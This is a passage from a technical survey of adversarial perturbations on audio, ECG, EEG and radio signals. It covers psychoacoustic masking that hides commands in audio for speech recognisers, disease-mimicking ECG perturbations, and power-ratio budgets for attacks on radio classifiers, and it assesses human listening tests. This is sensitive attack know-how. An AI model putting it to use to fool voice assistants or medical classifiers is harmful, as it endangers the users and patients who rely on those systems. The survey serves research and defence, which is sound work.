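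The attack starts with a loose limit on the perturbation's size, looks for a perturbation that produces the chosen phrase, then lowers the limit and tries again until it finds no solution. Carlini and Wagner ran it on 100 recordings with ten target phrases each. Every attack succeeded, and the perturbations averaged −31 dB, or 2.8 percent of the recording's peak. The 95 percent interval ran from −15 to −45 dB (18 to 0.6 percent of the peak). Harder tasks needed larger perturbations, such as an average of −20 dB to make classical music transcribe as speech.

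Carlini and Wagner conceded that the measure might be imperfect, but they expected any small enough perturbation to be imperceptible and invited readers to listen for themselves. They compared 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. The comparison shows the measure's weakness, because people can hear a room's background noise once the talking stops.

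Whether a perturbation at −31 dB is audible depends on its timing, duration and frequency, and on the playback volume, none of which the peak ratio measures. If a recording contains a shout and then a pause, the shout sets the limit for both, and a hiss that nobody hears under the shout may be obvious in the pause. In one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second, a perturbation of a single sample carries 42 dB less energy than one that reaches the same peak at every sample. The ear is also far more sensitive to tones of a few thousand hertz than to very low ones. Turning up the volume leaves the ratio unchanged but can make a faint hiss audible.

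### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound makes weaker sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses a model of masking to identify which parts of a recording can be discarded. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) uses the same model to find where an attacker can hide an adversarial perturbation.

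Their method divides the recording into short overlapping frames and computes the spectrum of each. From the original audio, the MP3 model then gives a hearing threshold H(t, k) for every frame t and frequency k. The perturbation should satisfy

20 log₁₀(|S(t, k) − M(t, k)| / max|S|) ≤ H(t, k),

where S is the original spectrum and M the modified one. At each step of the attack, the program works out how much room is left below the threshold at every point and scales the gradient accordingly, so that the largest changes go where a listener is least likely to hear them. A setting λ allows the perturbation to exceed the thresholds by a given number of decibels. This steers the perturbation without strictly limiting it, since a change at one frequency can spill over into its neighbours.

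Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a speech recogniser that was then widely used. They measured success by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the attacker's phrase, so a low rate meant a successful attack. Without hearing thresholds, the rate was 1.4 percent. With the thresholds and an allowance of 20 dB, it rose to 64 percent, and aligning the target phrase better with the recording lowered it to 36 percent. Given up to 5,000 steps instead of 500, the attack produced the exact phrase in 91 to 98 of 100 trials, depending on the settings.

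The perturbation's power was a poor guide to what people heard. The average PSR was −15.9 dB without hearing thresholds, −21.8 dB with an allowance of 20 dB and −19.4 dB with no allowance. The perturbation was therefore weakest with the 20 dB allowance. But with no allowance it exceeded the hearing thresholds by less, and listeners rated the audio slightly higher, although the difference in ratings was not statistically significant.

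Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 people transcribed original and attacked recordings. Their word error rate was 12.59 percent on the originals and 12.61 percent on the attacked versions. Nobody understood the hidden command, or recognised the perturbation as speech when it was played on its own. The second was a MUSHRA test, a standard method in which listeners compare several versions of a recording with the original, including a hidden copy of it and a deliberately poor version, and rate each from 0 to 100. Among the 27 listeners whose results counted, attacks that used hearing thresholds scored significantly better than attacks that didn't, but the original usually scored higher than both. The attacks that used thresholds often scored about as well as the original in only one of nine sets, a recording of birdsong. People could therefore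 hear the change when they had the original for comparison, even though it did not affect what they understood.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned masking into a term that the attack minimises. They compute the threshold θₓ(k) in three steps for each window of 2,048 samples:

1. Compute the power at each frequency and shift the scale so that the strongest component is at 96 dB.
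2. Find the components that can mask others. Each must be a local peak, lie above the threshold of hearing in silence, and be the strongest within a narrow band around it.
3. Estimate how far each of these components raises the hearing threshold at nearby frequencies, and combine the results with the threshold in silence.

The penalty is the average, over all frequencies, of

max(p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0),

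where p_δ(k) is the perturbation's power in decibels on the same scale. It is zero wherever the perturbation lies below the threshold, however large its amplitude. Minimising this penalty from the start proved difficult, so the attack first finds a perturbation under a shrinking L∞ limit. It then drops that limit altogether and reduces the penalty. The weight on the penalty rises while the attack works and falls when it fails. Against Lingvo, a more modern recogniser than DeepSpeech, all 1,000 attacks produced the exact target sentence.

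For the listening tests, Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and removed three who got obvious control questions wrong. They compared their masked attack with the amplitude-limited attack of Carlini and Wagner, computed for the same target phrases. Each person received one of three questions and answered it for 20 items:

| Question | No attack | Amplitude-limited attack | Masked attack |
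|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two is more natural? (chose the original) | 50% by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The first question is closest to a real attack, because a victim seldom has the original. On that question, the masked attack was statistically indistinguishable from clean audio. When people had the original, they did better than guessing and improved slightly during the test. People could hear the amplitude-limited attack's perturbations under every question, although these had been expected to go unheard.

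Masking also worked less well when the attack had to withstand room echoes. Qin and colleagues made a version that still worked about half the time with simulated echoes, but listeners heard noise in 83 percent of those recordings, compared with 6 percent of clean ones in the same round.

### Removing what people cannot hear

If attackers hide perturbations in sounds that people cannot hear, a defender can remove those sounds before the model receives them. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, retrained Kaldi on audio that had passed through two filters. One keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz, roughly the range of speech. The other sets every component to zero unless it exceeds the hearing threshold by at least Φ decibels. The defence aims to force the attacker to use audible sounds and places no limit on the perturbation's size.

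Ordinary speech recognisers use inaudible sounds. Removing these sounds from the input of an unmodified Kaldi raised its word error rate on normal speech from 5.9 to 8.7 percent. The retrained version did about equally well with and without them.

Eisenhofer and colleagues then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of the filters, trying to insert "send secret financial report" into 50 recordings. They tried four step sizes and kept the least noisy success for each recording. The table gives the average PSR of these successes, computed over stretches of 16 milliseconds:

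| System | Successful attacks | PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | −8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | −3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | +4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | +7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | +15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

The paper's main result is that attackers had to add 24.33 dB more noise, which is the difference between the first row and Φ = 12, where only two attacks succeeded. With Φ = 0, which removes only sounds that are inaudible according to the hearing model, every attack succeeded and the noise rose by only about 5 dB. Most of the protection comes from also removing sounds that people can hear faintly. Removing those sounds also raises the word error rate on normal speech, which was 7.8 percent at Φ = 14, against 6.1 percent at Φ = 0.

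In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated attacked speech, music and birdsong. The ratings differed strongly between versions, but the main statistical test compared six versions at once, including the untouched original and a deliberately degraded copy, so those two account for part of the effect. An audible attack is a smaller threat only if somebody is listening, because a voice assistant in an empty room would still carry out the command.

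### Speech denoisers in 2025

In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) set a stricter masking limit. They attacked four models of the kind that video-calling software already uses to remove background noise from speech. Listeners had still noticed earlier masked attacks, so the researchers lowered all the hearing thresholds by 12 dB. They also added masking over time, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones just before and after it. After every PGD step, they clipped the perturbation's spectrum to these thresholds, much as ordinary PGD clips each sample to ε. This made the thresholds a hard limit, whereas Qin and colleagues had used a penalty, which let an attack exceed the thresholds if doing so helped it succeed.

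The attack lowers a computed intelligibility score for the denoiser's output. It could make all four models output gibberish, although it often failed on one, Full-SubNet+, because that model's gradients became too large to use. Attacks under plain L2 or L∞ limits needed louder and more audible perturbations to do the same damage.

Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took part in the human tests, which covered the other three models and used an even tighter limit. They could transcribe almost none of the words in the denoisers' output after an attack, although the attacked input remained reasonably intelligible. In an ABX test, where listeners choose which of two recordings matches a third, they were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, but results varied widely across listeners and recordings, and Schwarzer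 and colleagues acknowledge that a less cautious test might have found a significant difference. Some listeners may well have heard some of the perturbations.

The attacker's goal was also easier than in the earlier work, because any gibberish counted as success. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make the denoiser output a chosen sentence, the computed scores were good but the sentence was barely audible. A single imperceptible perturbation used on many utterances caused only minor damage, so an attacker would need to know in advance what the speaker was going to say. In simulated rooms, they had to relax the limit by lowering the thresholds by only 6 dB, which made a slight crackling audible.

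### Square waves in a heart trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage as a line, and a doctor reads the shape of that line. PGD adds a perturbation that resembles a square wave, which looks nothing like a heartbeat even when ε is small. PGD's steps use only the sign of the gradient, so most samples end up at the limits of the budget, +ε or −ε. Neighbouring samples often share a sign, so the perturbation stays at one level for a while and then jumps to the other.

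Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, removed the jumps by averaging each value with its neighbours. Their attack optimises an underlying series θ and adds a smoothed version of it to the trace:

x_adv = x + (1/5) Σᵢ (θ ⊛ Kᵢ).

The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, here a moving weighted average. The five sets of weights Kᵢ are bell-shaped and cover 5 to 19 samples, or up to about 63 milliseconds at the dataset's 300 samples per second. The program limits θ to ±ε. Because the weights are positive and sum to one, the smoothed perturbation also stays within ±ε. The gradient passes through the averaging, so the perturbation is optimized to still work after smoothing.

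The attack targeted a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms from a single pair of electrodes. It changed the network's answer on 74 percent of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists, one of them an expert in the heart's electrical activity, compared 250 pairs of original and smoothed adversarial traces and judged that both traces belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 pairs. They also tried to pick out the adversarial trace in 100 pairs for each attack, and succeeded 95 percent of the time with PGD and 62 percent with the smoothed version.

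Both attacks seem to have had the same L∞ budget, so the difference between 95 and 62 percent comes mainly from the shape of the perturbation, although smoothing also reduces its average size. Han and colleagues called the smoothed traces indistinguishable from the originals. That is slightly too strong, because the electrical specialist was right on 65 percent of the 100 pairs, and someone guessing would do that well less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers published the work in *Nature Medicine* the following year as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

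Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, replaced the norm itself. Their attack minimises

d_smooth(δ) = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁),

the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples of the perturbation. This amounts to a squared L2 norm that penalises fast changes much more than slow ones. At 300 samples per second, a 50 Hz ripple costs over 2,000 times as much as a 1 Hz wave of the same amplitude. A constant shift costs nothing, whatever its size, and neither does a steady ramp. Chen and colleagues therefore also keep the mean and variance of the attacked trace fixed.

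In one study, 57 online workers without medical training saw an original trace and two attacked versions, and chose the version that looked closer to the original. They chose the smooth perturbation over the L2 one in 81 percent of 600 comparisons, each decided by a majority of five people. This shows that the smooth perturbation is less visible, but it doesn't establish whether people would fail to notice either one.

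Three cardiologists then classified 12 original traces and 36 attacked versions. All three gave every attacked trace the same diagnosis as its original, even for the L2 attacks, which produced small repeated peaks that Chen and colleagues describe as almost impossible in a heart rhythm. This is probably because the cardiologists diagnosed rhythm from the intervals between the tall peaks, while most of the perturbation lay in the troughs. They apparently noticed some of the small disturbances, since they thought these might be instrument noise. A test of diagnosis can confirm that the label is still correct, but it is a weak test of whether an expert would see or suspect tampering.

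More recently, some researchers have stopped trying to make the change invisible. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, argue that doctors dismiss faint jitter as an artefact, so an attack meant to fool them as well should look like disease. They allow changes of up to 0.1 millivolts on some leads (the different views of the heart that an ECG records) and 0.2 on others, 10 to 20 times the 10 microvolts typical of earlier work. Ten microvolts is a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper, but a trace on a screen can be enlarged, so visibility depends on the scale, just as audibility depends on the volume. They also require the perturbation to stay below 15 Hz and vary smoothly over about 50 milliseconds.

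A single perturbation of this kind changed 82 percent of the answers from the network it was computed on and 58 percent of those from a second network. An ordinary universal perturbation that was filtered after it was computed changed 80 percent on the first network and 17 percent on the second. On a third type of network, the filtered version did slightly better, changing 35 percent of the answers compared with 31 percent.

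About 90 percent of the successful attacks produced a diagnosis of heart attack, although Jia and Liao had not targeted any particular error. The perturbation raised the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the main peak, which is one sign doctors use to diagnose a heart attack. Common diagnostic thresholds are a rise of 0.1 millivolts in most leads and around 0.2 in two of the chest leads, about the same size as the attack's limits. It is debatable whether the network is making a mistake, because although the patient is healthy, the trace now looks like a sick patient's and a competent reader might make the same diagnosis. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found the altered traces plausible, but do not give the number of cardiologists or their error rates.

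### Brain recordings and their signal-to-noise figures

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) applied the image rule directly to EEG. They limited the change to every sample of every channel to ε and used a form of FGSM that doesn't need correct labels. They describe the result as hardly noticeable, based on a plot. The limit applies to the normalised signals, so the same ε corresponds to different voltages in their three datasets.

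A year later, *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attacked spellers, which let people with severe paralysis type by looking at characters on a screen. In one kind, rows and columns of letters flash in turn, and the brain responds about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the letter the user wants flashes. In the other, each character flickers at its own frequency, and the frequency of the character the user is looking at appears in the EEG. The attacker prepares a fixed perturbation from training data and adds it as soon as a recording starts.

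They report the signal's power divided by the perturbation's, the inverse of the PSR:

| Speller | PSR | Success in forcing the attacker's character |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing rows and columns | below −20 dB | above 90% on average |
| Flickering characters | about −25 dB | 70–100% for six of eight people |

Random noise of the same power had almost no effect on either speller, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much damage a perturbation can do.

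Zhang and colleagues judged from plots whether their perturbations were visible. For the first speller, they compared single recordings, averages over many recordings, and maps of energy by frequency and scalp position, and could barely see a difference. Averaging is a sensible check because it suppresses random brain activity more than a disturbance that recurs at the same moment. However, the attackers made this judgement themselves, and there is no figure comparable to the 62 percent for heart traces. A PSR of −20 dB also does not guarantee that perturbations in other signals will go unnoticed. The masked speech attacks of Schönherr and colleagues had about the same ratio, and listeners usually rated them below the original.

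### Measures of shape

People who look at a plotted line mostly judge its overall shape. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people ranked curves by similarity, and rankings based on dynamic time warping came closer to the human ones than rankings based on Euclidean distance, which is the L2 norm of the difference. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses two series in time until they match as well as possible, and then adds up the remaining differences:

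DTW(a, b) = min over π of Σ (aᵢ − bⱼ)², summed over the pairs (i, j) in π.

Here π is an alignment that pairs every sample of one series with at least one sample of the other, without going back in time. If a heartbeat arrives 20 milliseconds late, the L2 distance from the original is large because the peaks no longer line up, but the warping distance is close to zero.

The measure has two drawbacks for an attack. First, ordinary time warping is not differentiable, and a smooth version, Soft-DTW, compares every pair of samples, which means 81 million pairs for a 30-second ECG. In Chen and colleagues' test, each Soft-DTW step took 12.28 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for d_smooth, and the resulting traces still had suspicious spikes. Second, time warping tolerates changes in timing, which can determine the diagnosis in an ECG. Making an irregular rhythm regular can add little warping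 distance, although a cardiologist would see a different condition.

Some attacks also limit the frequencies a perturbation can use. Chen and colleagues' second attack, designed for signals injected into a live recording, leaves out everything below 0.05 Hz and the mains frequencies of 50 and 60 Hz, because ECG machines filter those out anyway. Jia and Liao allow only frequencies below 15 Hz. SFAttack (2025), an attack on time-series classifiers, favours high frequencies, on the grounds that slow changes, including the flat stretches of a square wave, are easier to see in a plot. It also limits the perturbation to shapelets, the short stretches of a series that are most typical of a class. Its perturbations were 17.4 percent (about 1.7 dB) smaller than those of earlier attacks, whereas the tests on speech and heart traces found much larger differences in detection that size did not explain.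 The best frequencies depend on the signal. Fast jitter stands out on a clean heart trace but may vanish in a noisy series such as electricity use, where a slow bump would be easier to see.

Another approach compares the altered series with other series of its class. TSFool (2022), also an attack on time-series classifiers, uses a ratio called the camouflage coefficient. This is the altered series' distance from the centre of its original class divided by its distance from the centre of the newly assigned class, with each distance scaled by the typical spread of that class. A value below 1 means that the series still resembles its original class more than the new one. The ratio can flag small changes that make the new label reasonable, which a norm alone would miss. However, the centre of a class can be a poor reference. Averaging heart traces whose beats fall at different times blurs the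 peaks, and the result may not resemble any real trace.

A model can also learn what plausible signals look like. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) reports that perturbing raw ECGs often produces implausible waveforms. It therefore perturbs a compact code for the ECG, which a decoder turns back into a waveform. The attack can produce only waveforms that the decoder can output, so its realism depends on how well the decoder learned the real ones.

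### What the human tests mean for amplitude limits

An amplitude limit can guarantee that nobody notices a perturbation if it keeps every change below what a person can perceive at the actual volume or plotting scale. Such a limit has to be an absolute level, because the same fraction of a signal's peak or range can fall above or below the threshold of perception. The perturbations in the first DeepSpeech attacks averaged −31 dB, or 2.8 percent of the peak, which is close to the 3.1 percent of full scale that a limit of 8/255 allows in images. When Qin and colleagues applied the same method to another recogniser, most people heard noise in the result.

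Above the threshold of perception, amplitude poorly predicted whether people detected a perturbation. People heard noise in 66 percent of recordings without masking and 23 percent with it, although the masked attack had no amplitude limit in its final stage. Detection also depended on what listeners were asked. They heard hardly more noise in the masked recordings than in clean audio, but often picked out the original when they could compare the two. A claim of imperceptibility therefore needs to state who was looking or listening, whether they had the original, and whether they knew that some signals had been altered.

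## Power ratios: measuring a perturbation against the signal and the noise

Hardly anyone looks at raw radio samples, so researchers who attack radio models usually compare a perturbation with two things that every receiver has to deal with, the signal and the noise. The basis of comparison is mean power. For n IQ samples, the perturbation's mean power is

P_δ = (1/n) Σ |δᵢ|²,

and the same average gives the signal power P_x and the noise power P_n. Dividing these powers by one another gives three ratios:

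PSR = P_δ / P_x, PNR = P_δ / P_n, SNR = P_x / P_n.

The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) has already appeared in earlier sections. The other two are the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Multiplying PSR by SNR cancels the signal power and leaves PNR, and in decibels the multiplication becomes an addition:

PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB].

Suppose a signal has 100 times the power of the noise (20 dB) and a perturbation has a thousandth of the power of the signal (−30 dB). The perturbation then has a tenth of the power of the noise, which is a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of −10 dB.

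### Why radio engineers limit power

A limit on either ratio is a form of L2 limit. An attacker has to supply power from a battery and an amplifier, and regulators restrict that power.

Recorded values have no fixed scale. A receiver turns its amplification up for a weak signal and down for a strong one, and software often rescales the values again. An L∞ budget of 0.01 would mean something different after each change, but PSR stays the same because the signal and the perturbation scale together. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, give this as their reason for replacing a distance limit with a power ratio. Filters and echoes also spread the energy of each sample over its neighbours, so an L∞ limit on single samples at the attacker's transmitter may not hold at the receiver.

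The drawback of a power limit is that an attacker can concentrate the change in a few samples. In a recording of 128 IQ samples, a PSR of −20 dB allows a perturbation whose total energy is 1.28 times the signal's average energy per sample. An attacker who puts all of that energy into one sample can change it by more than the signal's root-mean-square amplitude.

### A perturbation no stronger than the noise

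Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, proposed PSR and PNR to measure adversarial perturbations. They attacked a modulation classifier, using the public RML2016.10a dataset and the convolutional network published with it. The dataset contains 220,000 simulated signals in eleven modulation schemes, eight digital and three analogue. Each signal consists of 128 IQ samples, or 256 numbers, and has one of 20 SNRs between −20 and 18 dB. They used half of the signals for training and half for testing.

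Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer:

1. For each of the eleven classes, compute the gradient of the loss for that class and scale it to length 1. Moving the input against this gradient makes the class more likely.
2. Find how far to move by bisection. Start with the interval from 0 to the largest allowed norm and try the midpoint. If the network still gives the right answer, the midpoint becomes the lower end of the interval, and otherwise the upper end. Repeat until the interval is short enough.
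3. Choose the class that needed the shortest move.

Unlike FGSM, which always uses its whole budget, this attack uses only as much as it needs to cause a misclassification. The bisection relies on the assumption that if a move along the line fools the network, longer moves will too, which isn't guaranteed. Flowers and colleagues increased the perturbation on a single signal and found that more power did not always help the attacker. The attack can therefore miss a smaller perturbation that works.

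By analogy with the rule that a person should not notice changes to an image, Sadeghi and Larsson suggested calling a perturbation imperceptible to a receiver, or nearly so, when PNR ≤ 1 (0 dB), because it is then no stronger than the noise. They did not test this limit on a detector. At PNR = 1, the perturbation and noise together have twice the power of the noise alone, and the analogy does not establish whether a statistical test would detect the difference.

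Sadeghi and Larsson plotted the network's accuracy against PNR at three SNRs. At all three, the network misclassified every signal when the perturbation was about as strong as the noise. Accuracy also dropped considerably when the perturbation had a tenth of the noise power, or much less. These are worst-case results because the attacker knew the network and the exact received signal, and added the perturbation directly to the network's input.

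### One perturbation for every signal, and plain noise

A real attacker rarely knows the signal in advance, so Sadeghi and Larsson also built a universal perturbation. They computed the gradient of the loss for each of a set of example signals, scaled every gradient to length 1 and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. The first principal component of this matrix is the direction v₁ that the gradients have most in common, and the universal perturbation is

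δ = p_max · v₁,

where p_max is the largest allowed L2 norm. The calculation gives v₁ only up to its sign, so an attacker may want to test both v₁ and −v₁.

Computing the universal perturbation from 50 example signals took 0.3 seconds. The earlier algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took between 20 and 31 seconds, depending on the PSR, and fooled the network less often. At a PSR of −10 dB, the new perturbation halved the network's accuracy. The timing test used signals with an SNR of 10 dB, at which a PSR of −10 dB equals a PNR of 0 dB. If the accuracy test used the same SNR, the universal perturbation only halved accuracy at a PNR where the signal-specific attack reduced it to zero.

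The universal perturbation worked almost as well when Sadeghi and Larsson computed it on a different network and shifted it by a random number of samples. The attacker therefore needed neither the classifier's parameters nor exact timing. DeSmet and colleagues had to train their perturbations under random shifts to get this property.

For comparison, Sadeghi and Larsson added Gaussian noise of the same power, as a conventional jammer would, and it did far less damage. A linear model helps explain why. If the model has n inputs and a weight vector w, a perturbation δ aligned with w shifts the output by ‖δ‖₂‖w‖₂. Random noise with the same norm points mostly in directions that don't affect the output, so its typical shift is smaller by a factor of √n. With 256 inputs the factor is 16, so noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to have the same typical effect.

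Measured advantages over noise tend to be smaller because a real network's gradient changes with the input. Flowers and colleagues used FGSM on a similar network and the same dataset, again with direct access to the input. The attack did more damage than Gaussian noise even at a PSR of −30 dB. At −10 dB, it pushed accuracy below random guessing, and noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same.

### The FGSM step for a chosen ratio

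FGSM needs a step size ε in the units of the model's input, so an attacker with a power budget has to work out which ε uses exactly that budget. FGSM moves I and Q by ε each. The perturbation of one IQ sample therefore has power ε² + ε² = 2ε², which gives

PSR = 2ε² / P_x, and so ε = √(PSR · P_x / 2).

Flowers and colleagues derive the same result from energy per symbol. A symbol is one unit of a digital transmission, such as a point in the IQ plane that stands for two bits, and a recording usually contains several samples of each symbol. If sps is the number of samples per symbol, the signal's energy per symbol is E_s = sps · P_x, which they set to 1. The sign pattern of the gradient, before scaling, has an energy per symbol of 2 · sps. Scaling it by ε multiplies this energy by ε², so the perturbation's energy is E_j = 2 · sps · ε². For a chosen ratio R = E_s/E_j in decibels, the step is

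ε = √(10^(−R/10) / (2 · sps)).

R is the negative of the PSR in decibels. The paper prints the exponent as −E_j/10, which is correct only if E_j there stands for the ratio R. With 8 samples per symbol and R = 10 dB, ε is √(0.1/16), or about 0.079.

Flowers and colleagues compare this value with the 0.007 that was enough for the panda. The signal's root-mean-square amplitude on this scale is only 0.35, so a step of 0.079 changes I and Q by 22 percent of that amplitude. Flowers and colleagues caution that the two values are not directly comparable. They suspect that part of the difference comes from input size, which was 256 numbers for the radio signal and nearly 200,000 for the image.

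In one experiment, three networks differed only in input length, with 128, 256 or 512 IQ samples. Without an attack, the network with the longest input was the most accurate. Once the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) rose above −55 dB, the network with 256 samples overtook it, and above −15 dB the order was reversed, with the shortest input the most accurate. At a fixed PSR, a longer input allows more total perturbation energy, so the number of samples should be reported with the PSR.

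The power needed also varied between signals. In two examples that Flowers and colleagues examined closely, a BPSK signal, which has two possible symbols, was misclassified only above a PSR of about −15 dB. A 16-QAM signal, whose sixteen symbols lie closer together, was misclassified above about −30 dB.

### From a fraction of the range to a power ratio

The same reasoning converts a range-relative bound into a PSR. Take a real signal that is centred on zero and swings between −A and A. Its range is 2A, so a budget of a fraction α of the range is ε = 2αA. If the perturbation changes every sample by +ε or −ε, as FGSM does, its power is ε² = 4α²A². Dividing by the signal's power gives

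PSR = 4α²C², with C = A / x_rms,

where x_rms is the signal's root-mean-square value. C, the crest factor, is the peak divided by this value, and C² is the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR). In decibels, PSR = 20 log₁₀(2α) + 20 log₁₀ C.

| Signal | C² | PSR at α = 1% | PNR at 10 dB SNR | α that gives a PSR of −20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square wave | 1 | −34 dB | −24 dB | 5.0% |
| Sine wave | 2 | −31 dB | −21 dB | 3.5% |
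| Signal with high peaks | 10 | −24 dB | −14 dB | 1.6% |

A budget of 1 percent of the range thus allows five times as much perturbation power, relative to the signal, when C² is 10 as it does for a sine wave. Wi-Fi and 5G signals often have such high peaks because they consist of many carriers whose peaks occasionally coincide. The image budget of 8/255 corresponds to a PSR of −21 dB for a sine wave and −14 dB for a signal with a C² of 10.

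The formula assumes that the budget is set relative to the signal's own range. If it is set relative to the sensor's full scale instead, A is half of that scale. For the humming machine described earlier, C² is then 20,000, which is why 1 percent of the accelerometer's full scale came to +9 dB. The formula also holds for IQ samples if the range and C are defined for I and Q separately, because the signal and the perturbation then both have two components.

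If a perturbation does not use the full ε at every sample, its PSR is at most 4α²C². The conversion does not work in reverse, because a PSR of −20 dB still allows a large change to a single sample.

### Radio fingerprints

Two recent studies used PSR to attack radio fingerprinting, in which a model identifies a transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded ten devices that use LoRa, a low-power radio technology for connected sensors. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two kinds of recurrent network to tell the devices apart. The table gives some of their results for attacks that aimed at any wrong answer:

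| Attack | Victim | PSR | Packets misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, victim fully known | CNN | −54 dB | 87.2% |
| PGD, victim fully known | CNN | −54 dB | 96.2% |
| Universal, victim's training data and network unknown | Recurrent (LSTM) | −30 dB | 88.2% |
| Universal, computed with other devices and another type of network | CNN | −18 dB | 81.7% |

In the last case, the perturbation also started late, to allow for the time an attacker needs to detect a packet. Gaussian noise of the same power caused almost no errors. Forcing a particular wrong answer took much more power. PGD made the CNN attribute 21 percent of packets to a chosen device at −30 dB, 72 percent at −25 dB and 99 percent at −5 dB. The error rate under the universal attacks levelled off at about 90 percent, because at high power the networks attributed every packet to the same device, and a tenth of the packets did come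 from that device.

Ma and colleagues added these perturbations to the network's input rather than to the radio wave. The input was a spectrogram (a picture of power by time and frequency) that software had already processed to remove the effects of the radio channel, and the PSR compares values in that picture. A PSR of −54 dB is four millionths of the signal's power, which would be very little for a radio attack, but the transmit power needed to produce the same change in the spectrogram could be very different.

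Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack*, attacked a network that finds transmissions in a spectrogram, then converted the altered spectrogram back into a signal. With PGD, a perturbation with 2 percent of the spectrogram's L2 norm came to 9.7 percent of the signal's L2 norm on average. Squaring these norm ratios gives power ratios of −34 dB and about −20 dB, so the same attack looks 14 dB weaker on the spectrogram. Part of the difference is conversion error, since converting an unaltered spectrogram back changed the signal by 4.7 percent. The attack lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard score for such networks, from 0.815 to 0.534, whereas random noise with the same 2 percent ratio left it at 0.82.

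Li and colleagues also argue that a single SNR does not suit recordings that contain many transmissions at different times and frequencies. PSR has the same weakness. If one transmission is 25 dB weaker than the recording's total signal power, a perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB that occupies only that transmission's time and frequency is 5 dB stronger than the transmission.

Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, use the perturbation as a defence. The transmitter adds it to its own Wi-Fi signal to keep an eavesdropper from recognising the transmitter, and the intended receiver filters it out. The eavesdropper's model decides whether a transmitter belongs to a group of trusted devices. Yuan and Sahay want the PSR below 0 dB so that the perturbation does not overpower the signal. This is a loose limit, since it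 allows a perturbation almost as strong as the signal.

An eavesdropper that took no precautions began to make more errors at a PSR of around −35 dB, and its accuracy eventually dropped to 30 percent under FGSM and 20 percent under PGD. One that classified spectrograms instead of IQ samples had an accuracy of 88 percent without an attack. Under PGD, its accuracy held up until about −19 dB and then dropped to 60 percent if its network had the same design as the receiver's. With a different design, it stayed near 80 percent. According to Yuan and Sahay, the spectrogram model was more robust because it relied on middle frequencies, while perturbations under an L2 limit mostly affected high frequencies and those under an L∞ limit mostly affected low ones. The transmitter had computed its perturbations against a model that used IQ samples. If it had anticipated the spectrogram model, it could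 presumably have put more power into the frequencies that model relied on.

L2 and L∞ budgets are also easy to confuse. The study gives both kinds of attack the same limit, √P_T, and describes both as meeting the power budget ‖δ‖₂² ≤ P_T, but only the L2 attack does. The L∞ version of FGSM changes each of 512 numbers by √P_T, so its energy is 512 P_T, which exceeds the budget by 27 dB. Plots of accuracy against PSR avoid this problem if the PSR is calculated from the perturbation actually added.

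### Neural receivers

In a 5G neural receiver, a network replaces several conventional processing steps and estimates how likely each transmitted bit is to be 0 or 1. An error-correcting decoder then uses these estimates to recover the message. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attacked two such receivers in simulation. They set the L2 budget directly from the PSR:

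ε² = N_c · 10^(PSR/10), with the PSR in decibels.

N_c is the number of complex values the attacker can change, here 3,584 (two antennas, 14 time slots and 128 frequencies), and the signal has an average power of 1 per value. At −10 dB, ε is about 18.9, which is much larger than the L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Spread over all 3,584 values, it is a root-mean-square change of 0.32 per value.

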